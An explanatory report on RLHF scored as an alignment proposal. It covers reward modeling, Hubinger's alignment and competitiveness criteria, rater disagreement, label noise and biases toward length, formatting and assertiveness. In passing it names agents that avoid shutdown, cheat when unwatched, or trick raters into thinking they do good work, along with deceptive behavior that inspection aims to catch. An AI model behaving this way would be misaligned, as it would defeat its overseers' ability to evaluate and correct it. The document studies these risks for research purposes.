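# Reinforcement learning from human feedback scored as an alignment proposal: outer alignment, inner alignment and competitiveness

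## What RLHF is and the four questions it is scored on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgments of their behavior. For a language model, raters read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a separate network to predict the raters' choices, then train the language model to write answers that this network scores highly. They use RLHF to turn a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. Several of the researchers behind RLHF also saw it as progress on alignment, the problem of building AI systems that act as people intend.

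Producing a useful assistant doesn't show that RLHF is a sound answer to that problem. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares eleven proposals on four questions. Is the training objective the right one (outer alignment)? Does training produce a model disposed to pursue that objective (inner alignment)? Can a developer with a lead over its rivals use the method without losing that lead (training competitiveness)? Is the product good enough at the jobs people want done (performance competitiveness)? The eleven include a close relative of RLHF but not plain RLHF itself.

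### From one prompt to a trained policy

A pretrained language model has learned only to predict the next piece of text on internet pages. If a user asks it whether it is safe to refreeze thawed chicken, it may respond with more questions about chicken, because many web pages continue that way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the three-step remedy that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.

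The fine-tuned model can now produce two answers to the chicken question. Answer A is that refreezing is safe if the chicken thawed in the refrigerator, though the texture will suffer. Answer B is that you should never refreeze thawed meat. A is accurate, while B is shorter and sounds firmer. A rater chooses between them, and the recorded choice is a comparison label. To collect labels faster, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

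Reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than people can supply, so a reward model stands in for the raters. It is a language model with its final layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Training fits these numbers to the labels through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that also resembles the way chess ratings predict results:

P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

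Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) is the score of answer A, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. For example, if A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 73%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Lowering the loss over many thousands of labels raises the scores of preferred answers relative to the others.

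The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every answer to the chicken question would not change any prediction, so the scores rank answers to the same prompt but don't indicate whether even the best one is acceptable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a shift also leaves the ideal result of the next step unchanged.

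That step is policy optimization. "Policy" is the term for the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, in InstructGPT's case proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts here and no human labels at all. The quantity to maximize is the score minus a penalty:

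E[ r(x, y) ] − (1/η) · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The symbol π stands for the policy in training, y for an answer drawn from it, and E for the average over prompts and answers. The reference policy π_ref is the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference. The larger the optimization pressure η, the less that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues write β for the penalty coefficient 1/η and give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

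The best possible policy for this objective has an exact form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( η · r(x, y) ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt sum to one. Many texts drop it and write π ∝ π_ref · exp(η·r). For a given prompt, the objective equals (1/η) · [ log Z(x) − KL( π ‖ π* ) ]. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL term is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets this result as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence that updates it.

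To illustrate the effect of η, suppose that A and B are the only possible answers, that their scores are again 1.5 and 0.5, and that the reference policy writes B 80% of the time.

| Optimization pressure η | Probability of answer A | KL divergence from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 1.61 |

An answer that the reference policy would never give stays impossible however strong the optimization pressure, but a rare answer with a high score becomes exponentially more likely relative to lower-scoring answers as the pressure increases. The formula doesn't take into account whether refrozen chicken is safe to eat, so if raters had favored B and the scores had been reversed, the same arithmetic would have driven the probability of A toward zero.

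Actual training only approximates π*. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes such limiting results as merely suggestive of what happens in practice, and notes that developers can also restrain a policy by stopping training once the KL divergence reaches a threshold. The formula is therefore a better guide to what the objective favors than to what a given training run produces.

### What its proponents claimed for it

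Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the idea up to deep neural networks, training agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and said which showed the better behavior, typically in three to five seconds. Between half an hour and five hours of this feedback was enough for most tasks, and it covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a behavior for which it is unclear how to write a reward function by hand.

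Alignment was part of the motive for RLHF from the start. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A designer who cannot define success exactly will write down a rough substitute, and the robot may satisfy it without doing what the designer wanted. People can often recognize good behavior that they can neither define nor demonstrate, and RLHF uses that ability by asking them to compare behaviors.

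Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) built a research program on this idea in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They divided the problem into learning what to achieve, which is the reward model's part, and learning how to achieve it, which is the policy's. They aimed to solve a whole class of safety problems at once, including agents that avoid shutdown, cause needless side effects or cheat when nobody is watching. They argued that if some course of behavior avoids all these problems, then there is a reward function for which that behavior is optimal. This does not guarantee that human feedback will find that function, so they also assumed that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They cautioned that success was not guaranteed, and they did not address whose preferences an agent should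 follow.

InstructGPT moved the argument about RLHF from games to a commercial product. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. From this and related results, Ouyang and colleagues drew lessons for alignment research: the method needed few resources compared with pretraining, most of the capability lost through it could be recovered, and the model followed instructions even in areas where it had seen little human feedback. They said the model had been aligned to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

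In August of the same year OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) described RLHF as the company's main technique for aligning its deployed language models. It also stated plainly that OpenAI did not expect RLHF to be enough for artificial general intelligence, because the technique assumes that people can accurately evaluate what the system does. The company valued it as a component of later methods in which AI systems would help people with the evaluation. The claim to test is therefore the narrower one that RLHF aligns, at low cost, systems whose work people can check, and gives more ambitious methods something to build on.

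### Why the best policy and the actual policy need separate tests

Hubinger's criterion of outer alignment is whether we would like a model that really was trying to optimize the given reward. This is a question about the best possible policy for the objective, which makes sense because a weaker policy's errors can come from a bad objective, incomplete training or both, and its behavior alone does not show which. Better algorithms and more computing power also move policies closer to the optimum over time, so an objective that gives good results only while optimization is weak will give worse ones as the technology improves.

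Inner alignment concerns the policy that training actually produces. Many policies can give the same answers to every training prompt but differ on new prompts. Because they all earn the same reward in training, the objective doesn't determine which one training produces. That depends on the network's architecture, its earlier training and the optimization algorithm, so assessing inner alignment requires evidence about the model itself.

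The answer to the chicken question can go wrong in either way. If raters favor firm answers over accurate ones, the policy that best fits their labels will write B, and more thorough training will only make it do so more reliably. This is an outer failure, and fixing it requires changing the labels or the reward model. Suppose instead that raters always favor accurate answers, but the accurate answers to the training prompts all happen to include a qualification. A policy that adds qualifications everywhere would then score as well as one that aims at accuracy, but the two would differ on a question with a simple, unconditional answer. This is an inner failure, because the policy learned the wrong disposition from a sound reward.

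The outer question is harder for RLHF than the definition suggests because the objective has several layers. The policy is trained on the reward model's score, which is a fallible prediction of the raters' choices, and those choices are a fallible sign of quality. People also disagree about whether approval would be an acceptable objective even with careful raters. Leike and colleagues saw an advantage in being able to examine the reward model separately from the policy. The penalty term complicates the question further, because at any finite η the best policy is not the one with the highest score but π*, which retains much of the reference policy's character. The same reward model may therefore do no harm at η = 1 and considerable harm at η = 10.

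Hubinger later narrowed his terms in *clarifying inner alignment terminology*, which restricts inner alignment to models that internally search for ways to achieve some objective of their own and uses "objective robustness" for the general case. The broader sense is more useful for RLHF because it can be applied without first knowing whether a language model contains such a search. Under either usage, a model that passes both alignment tests aims at the right thing but can still make mistakes. Alex Turner is among those who oppose the split, and the Berkeley center CHAI summarizes his essay in *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023).

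Hubinger added the two competitiveness tests because a developer can avoid causing a catastrophe by building nothing, but that doesn't change what everyone else builds. A method is training competitive if a team, or group of teams, with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system would fill the economic roles for which people want advanced AI. A method can pass one test and fail the other, for instance by cheaply producing a system that few people want.

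### How Hubinger scored the nearest relative of RLHF

Of the eleven proposals, "narrow reward modeling + transparency tools" is the closest to RLHF. It applies the reward modeling of Leike and colleagues to one problem or domain. It also adds a detector that makes the agent halt in unfamiliar situations, and transparency tools that let people inspect the internal workings of both the reward model and the agent and give feedback on what they find.

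Hubinger reached no verdict on outer alignment. He required the reward model to be correct, in the limit of training, over the domain that the agent treats as familiar. That depends on the quality of the human feedback, how well the detector works, whether the agent can trick people into thinking it is doing a good job, and whether the reward model itself becomes an optimizer. In his analysis, inner alignment depended entirely on whether a person with transparency tools, but without AI help, could prevent deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behavior in either network. One way would be to verify that the agent is myopic, meaning it disregards consequences beyond its current step or episode, but this might limit the method to tasks with short-term rewards.

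Reward modeling looked somewhat better on competitiveness. It needs feedback rather than demonstrations, and feedback may be easier to obtain and more reliable. Hubinger was unsure, though, which way of teaching poorly defined tasks would be most efficient. His main worry about performance was narrowness, since a system confined to one domain cannot fill the roles of a general one.

Plain RLHF drops the inspection, the halting and the narrowness. Without inspection, developers cannot check the model's disposition directly during training and have to infer it from behavior. Without halting, the policy keeps answering, even when prompts are unlike any that the raters or the reward model evaluated. The KL penalty limits how far answers drift from the reference policy during training, but it does not make the finished model stop at an unfamiliar prompt. InstructGPT's fine-tuning data, for example,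 contained very little code and very little text in languages other than English, yet the model often followed instructions in both. Ouyang and colleagues reasonably welcomed this, because supervising every task by hand would be too expensive. A system built to Hubinger's description might have halted instead. RLHF thus avoids his main objection on performance by giving up inspection and halting, the two safeguards his case for alignment depended on.

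### RLHF among other training stages

In the training pipelines of 2025 and 2026, RLHF is one of several stages. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning. Developers also use training on AI feedback, in which a language model given written guidelines supplies some of the preferences, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, in which a program tests the result, for example by running code or comparing a solution with a known answer. A finished assistant's strengths and faults may come from any of these stages, so evidence about RLHF itself has to come from comparisons that isolate it. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, compared their RLHF models with models of the same GPT-3 architecture that had only supervised fine-tuning.

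Some developers also use comparison labels without reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) presents direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, as an alternative that takes the same data as RLHF. DPO rearranges the formula for π* to express an answer's reward as (1/η) · log( π* / π_ref ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which subtracts one answer's reward from another's, so developers can fit the policy to the labels directly, with no separate reward model. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and single-turn dialogue. Since both methods have the same ideal solution for the same implied reward, an objection to what the labels reward applies to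 both. Findings about the policy that training actually produces carry over less easily, because the two methods approach that solution in different ways.

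## How comparison labels are made and why raters disagree

### What a rater sees and records

Most raters work for contracting firms that developers pay for labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA built a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons this way. Two firms, Scale AI and Translated, supplied over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge answers to science questions, software engineering experience to judge code, and fluency to judge answers in languages other than English. Each rater saw a conversation and two answers to its last message, each written by a different model. Three to five raters judged each pair independently.

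Raters chose one of six grades, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, or marked that neither answer was valid. They also wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. They followed written guidelines on what to look for, such as whether comments made code readable and whether the code followed an established style. They could search the internet to check facts but could not use language models.

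An average item contained about 2,600 characters of conversation and two answers of about 1,700 characters each, or roughly 1,000 words in total. Reading alone would take about four minutes at an ordinary pace, compared with a few seconds to watch the video clips that Christiano and colleagues used.

The form had no option for a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had left it out of an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, to encourage raters to choose and to look harder at small differences. MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,500 comparisons with four raters per pair, does allow ties. *ResponseRank* (2025) removed the longest texts and counted ties in 26% of the remaining judgments. Without a tie option, close calls can still show up as split votes. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of pairs averaged out to no preference, and Wang and colleagues excluded them from training.

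A plain comparison label records only which answer won. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways developers have also used the strength of the preference. Some require a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the preference is stronger, some give strong preferences up to three times the weight in the training loss, and some treat each label as a probability, such as 95% for the strongest grade and 65% for the weakest. Developers pick these numbers by hand, and Afsharrad and colleagues object that no model of how people assign grades supports them. Their method learns the boundaries between grades from the data.

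Commercial developers disclose much less about their raters. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis that found the makers of major models almost stopped reporting raters' backgrounds and training after 2022.

### How often raters agree

Ouyang and colleagues reported that the contractors who labeled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anthropic collected the HH-RLHF dataset for an early assistant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes the dataset, reports about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

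Papers on newer datasets usually report Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The quadratic-weighted version penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four grades counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, calculated it for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 without removing any labels, and the NVIDIA teams calculated it for their own comparisons.

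| Dataset | Labels included | Weighted κ |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | All | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, preferences inferred from 1–5 ratings | All | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | All | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Three closest per pair, spread of at most two | 0.843 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | As above, without pairs that average zero | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Three closest per pair, spread of at most two | 0.890 |

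Filtering accounts for much of the difference between the top and bottom of the table. For each pair, the NVIDIA teams kept the three grades closest to one another and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. If the grades were −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair would be dropped. This selection necessarily raises measured agreement, so the figure of 0.890 describes only the labels that survived filtering and is a poor guide to how readily qualified people agree. In the unfiltered data, Zhang and colleagues found raters favoring opposite answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after setting aside pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference.

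### Slips, ambiguity, taste and values

Some disagreement comes from slips, such as clicking the wrong button, misreading an instruction or skimming an answer. Xu and colleagues class these as annotation errors, which better training, clearer guidelines and better interfaces can reduce. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), κ for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the contractor had put every rating through at least two human reviews. Part of that rise may have come from reviewers imposing a single standard on matters of taste.

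Raters can also disagree because the prompt is ambiguous. For example, one user asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server in the first person, while the other played the part by displaying a command prompt. Careful raters may prefer different answers because they understood the request differently. Zhang and colleagues attributed 20% of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref, and 22% of those in HelpSteer2, to underspecified prompts.

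Differences of taste were more common. Raters disagreed over length in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and over formatting in 20% and 32%. Asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another 53, and raters disagreed about which answer was better. Errors in the answers, such as invented facts, played a part in 14% and 24% of cases. Raters didn't necessarily miss these errors, since they may have noticed them and thought them minor. The percentages overlap because one disagreement can have several causes, and they come from only 50 cases per dataset. Agreement between the three researchers who classified the cases was a κ of just under 0.6. Even so, the results count against the common assumption that a dissenting label is usually a mistake.

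Some differences involve values or cultural background. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, as showing that preferences about model behavior are subjective and vary with context. The paper also reports a small study in Malaysia, where a question about the year of independence can reasonably get the answer 1957, for Malaya, or 1963, for the larger federation. Twenty participants judged answers to 107 prompts, many of them on contested local matters. Three people saw each prompt and could accept any number of its three answers. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers, so picking one winner would have hidden an alternative that most raters also found acceptable.

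Participants accepted 65% of all the answers. If each person had accepted each answer at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. That count shows that people often find several answers acceptable. The case for distinct cultural viewpoints depends on the reasons participants wrote down.

### Labels with no preference behind them

A rater may also have no settled preference to report. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly correlated, and many respondents seemed to have no stable opinion. Survey researchers call an answer given without an opinion a non-attitude. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that RLHF data contain many non-attitudes and that developers should check for them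 before deciding how to combine votes.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A constructed preference carries some information about what a person cares about, but it may change with the wording or the occasion. Measurement artifacts come from flaws in the task, such as confusing instructions. Genuine preferences stay fairly stable over time and across equivalent wordings. Ghafouri and colleagues would train on genuine preferences, treat constructed ones with caution, exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, and fix the task where it caused the problem. They also cite research showing that survey answers shift sharply once people can choose "I don't know", which is relevant to rating forms without a tie option.

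Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets with ratings from 0 to 100, for very similar items that the same person had rated. They counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent, which applied to 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms. In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, answer and model were identical. They attributed 25 of these to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to measurement artifacts and one to a genuine but unsettled view. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive.

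The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the 44 cases, but this share doesn't apply to labels in general, because all of the cases were already known to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues define non-attitudes as arising where the content offers no basis for a preference, so an erratic rating of a greeting counts as one almost by definition.

Someone who is generous one day and strict the next will rate the same greeting inconsistently, but may still choose it every time when comparing it with a particular alternative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be more direct than rating one, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their argument is more persuasive for judgments about harm, political neutrality or controversial advice.

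In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts said the same thing in different words, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points, although this result comes from only three pairs of prompts. The more inconsistent half of the raters judged prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the other half. Excluding highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient, collecting more votes will not average out their errors. A ceiling effect could explain part of the 13-point gap, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

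Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, and varied with wording and content, which counts against the simpler explanation that erratic ratings come from inattention. They also address the objection that a good statistical model can absorb such variation. They agree that a person who picks answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning, but argue that such a model cannot by itself distinguish this person from one whose choices depend on presentation order or on nothing at all. It is still unknown whether filtering raters by consistency produces a better reward model.

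### Estimates of noise and what they count

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 39% of labels are wrong in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, which draws its preferences from online forums, but only 3.6% in HelpSteer, a predecessor of HelpSteer2. The estimates come from Cleanlab, a program that compares each label with the prediction of a classifier that was not trained on that label. If the classifier confidently predicts a different label, Cleanlab flags the original as a probable error. The estimated noise rate is the share of labels flagged.

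This method cannot distinguish a mistake from a minority opinion. Suppose 70% of raters like short answers and 30% like long ones. A classifier that doesn't know who gave each label will learn to predict the majority's choice, and Cleanlab may flag the minority's labels even though everyone reported their preference correctly. If all raters share the same mistake, the classifier learns it too, and the mistaken labels aren't flagged.

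Data format may also explain part of the difference between datasets. HelpSteer contains ratings of single answers, while HH-RLHF and SHP contain comparisons. Pan and colleagues' method needs a separate label for each answer, and they count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, twice the number of comparisons in its training set. If they marked each winning answer as good and each losing answer as bad, a good answer that lost to a better one would look mislabeled. The estimates of 39% and 3.6% therefore don't show that HH-RLHF's raters made eleven times as many mistakes.

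### What noise does to the reward

Random errors weaken a preference without reversing it. If a share p of careful judgments favors answer A and a share ρ of labels flips at random, the share recorded for A is

p′ = (1 − ρ) · p + ρ · (1 − p)

If the true preference is 80% and 20% of labels are flipped, the preference recorded in the labels is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The Bradley–Terry model converts a preference share p into a gap between two scores by taking its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The illustrative figures below all assume that 20% of labels are flipped.

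| True share for A | Recorded share | True log-odds | Recorded log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 77% | 2.94 | 1.21 |

A stays ahead of B as long as fewer than half the labels flip. Stronger preferences still produce larger gaps, but those gaps shrink the most. Noise also makes each label less informative, so establishing a 68% majority takes nearly four times as many labels as establishing an 80% majority with the same confidence. A developer can offset some of the shrinkage by raising η, because the ideal policy depends on η multiplied by the reward.

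The recorded 68% could equally come from error-free labels in a population where 68% of people prefer A. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that the Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between scores. Giving each answer a variance as well as an average score doesn't solve the problem, because multiplying all the averages and standard deviations by the same number leaves every predicted choice unchanged. They therefore add coarse quality labels for individual answers, such as good, normal or bad.

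Noise does more damage when it varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose that 80% of careful judgments favor the better answer on both an easy prompt and a hard one, but that 5% of labels flip on the easy prompt and 40% on the hard one. The better answer then wins 77% of recorded labels on the easy prompt and 56% on the hard one, which gives score gaps of 1.21 and 0.24. Because the first gap is five times the second, no single value of η corrects both. Raising η enough for the hard prompt puts too much optimization pressure on the easy one. If raters get more than half the labels wrong on some type of prompt, the error consistently favors the worse answer, and collecting more labels only makes the reward model more likely to score that answer higher.

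Pan and colleagues express the problem through the expected training loss, which for an item x is

(1 − ρ(x)) · L_true(x) + ρ(x) · L_wrong(x)

Here ρ(x) is the chance of a wrong label, L_true is the loss against the correct label and L_wrong is the loss against an incorrect one. Ordinary training minimizes the sum, so wrong labels have the most influence on the items raters find hardest.

Their experiments test a simpler kind of noise, with flip rates that don't depend on the prompt. They trained a small network on the internal representations of an existing reward model, flipped some of the training labels and tested it on unaltered labels. Their noise-filtering method explained 38% of the variance in HelpSteer's test labels when 5% of training labels were flipped, and 31% when 20% were. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety judgments, it explained 79% and 77%. With 20% flipped, ordinary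 training explained 9% on HelpSteer and 64% on PKU-SafeRLHF. Without results for ordinary training at lower flip rates, it is unclear how much of this shortfall came from the noise.

Pan and colleagues also used the reward models to train policies. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful content, a policy based on Qwen2.5-7B gave safe answers 72.7% of the time after ordinary reward modeling and 74.5% after noise filtering. On a second test, FFT, the figures were 21.7% and 26.8%. These comparisons vary the training method rather than the noise rate, so they measure the gain from filtering but not how quickly a policy deteriorates as labels get worse. Policy optimization lasted only 20 steps, so it is unclear whether the difference would grow under stronger optimization.

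## What raters reward besides quality

Label bias occurs when raters consistently favor some feature other than the quality the developer wants. Unlike random error, it does not average out over many labels, and the reward model learns it along with everything else that predicts raters' choices.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, express this by adding a bias term to the Bradley–Terry formula. If answer A has some feature that answer B lacks, such as being much longer, then

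P(A beats B) = σ( q(A) − q(B) + θ )

Here q is the quality the developer cares about and θ is the rater's bias toward the feature. If, for example, the two answers are equally good and θ is 1, raters pick A 73% of the time. The recorded share is typically within about four percentage points of 73% with 100 labels and within half a point with 10,000, so collecting more labels doesn't move it toward the correct 50%. A reward model that fits these labels scores A too high by 1, and the ideal policy then multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(η·θ). That factor is 2.7 at η = 1, 20 at η = 3 and about 22,000 at η = 10.

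The labels would be the same if A really were better by one point. Ferrara and colleagues prove that when raters judge overlapping sets of comparisons, how their biases differ can be inferred from their choices, but the size of the bias they share cannot.

They also planted a known bias to see how training would affect it. Every answer in their test data ended with a signature, and 60 simulated raters on average favored women's names and names associated with Black Americans. The starting models used each group of names about half the time. After DPO, both models they tested signed with the favored kind of name at least 96% of the time.

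### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's gains come from a preference for long answers. They trained reward models and policies on three datasets, of which only WebGPT has labels from human raters. Lengths are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process and generate.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Raters | Forum upvotes | Generated automatically |
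| Longer answer preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For the last row, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT, the policy's answers before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so little data supports the 2% figure. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%.

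On WebGPT, the human labels were only slightly biased toward longer answers compared with the reward model. During training, the model was nearly undecided on most pairs. Its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the supervised model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary RLHF, and the other two datasets gave similarly close results. Language models simulated the raters in these comparisons and may favor length. But length alone did not determine their ratings. Picking the longest of eight answers from the supervised model produced longer text than the length-only policy and won 48% of the time.

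More recent data also show a preference for longer answers. In MultiPref, Ferrara and colleagues found that answers at least one and a half times as long as the alternative won with log-odds of 0.99, or about 73% of the time. DPO on those labels lengthened a small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens and a larger model's from 310 to 378. In HH-RLHF, however, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that length and other single features had only weak effects on their own.

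### Formatting

In MultiPref, answers with Markdown (a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type) won about as often as long answers did, with log-odds of 0.98. DPO added 96 tokens to the small model's answers but raised the share with Markdown only from 58% to 62%, a change within the variation between training runs. How strongly the labels favor a feature is therefore a poor predictor of how much training will change the policy.

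People may also favor formatting less strongly than the AI judges that often stand in for them. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a small human check in which two annotators favored the Markdown version in 57% of their verdicts on 30 pairs, give or take 13 percentage points. Four of the five AI judges favored it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the annotators did.

### Assertive tone

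A confident tone can hide errors from raters. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, another marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers were. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error.

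Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They marked more errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas Hosking and colleagues found fewer, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers left out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction. Their own checks are not a neutral standard, but it is hard to explain by differences in the answers alone why the two error counts moved in opposite directions.

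The correlation between assertiveness and overall quality scores was 0.68. This doesn't show how much raters reward tone for its own sake, since a model may write more confidently when it has a better answer. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got the same quality ratings, which is some evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive.

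### Edits that change one feature

In ordinary comparisons, a longer answer usually also contains more information, so raters may be right to prefer it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) separated length from content by editing answers. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature, so both versions were GPT-4o rewrites. To add jargon, for example, it turned a plain remark about blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature.

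People preferred the padded answer in 34% of the pairs with a clear majority, while the four reward models scored it higher in 60%. For jargon, the figures were 21% and 48%. The reward models also favored the vaguer answer about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs, although the researchers judged these pairs themselves. People and models agreed much more closely on lists, and the models favored the structured version 90% of the time.

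The gap on length suggests that some of the apparent rater bias arises when the reward model generalizes. People may pick longer answers for their content, and the model then rewards padding that the same people would reject. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a simpler origin for the preference for lists in the training data, where the structured answer had won 65.5% of the pairs in which only one answer was structured.

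### Votes on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, ranks models by public votes. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The operators fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, with one strength score per model. Style control adds the difference in style between the two answers:

log-odds(A beats B) = s_A − s_B + γ · (style_A − style_B)

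Here, s is a model's strength and γ is the advantage from style. γ can be estimated from the votes because the same model writes answers of different lengths. This assumes that a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones. If the extra length adds useful information, the adjustment removes some real quality.

Users had been asking why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high on the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard and Claude so low. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) reports that the ranking changed once LMSYS controlled for length and Markdown. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the adjustment to emoji and emotional tone. LMArena cautions that this analysis is observational, and that positive answers may also tend to be better.

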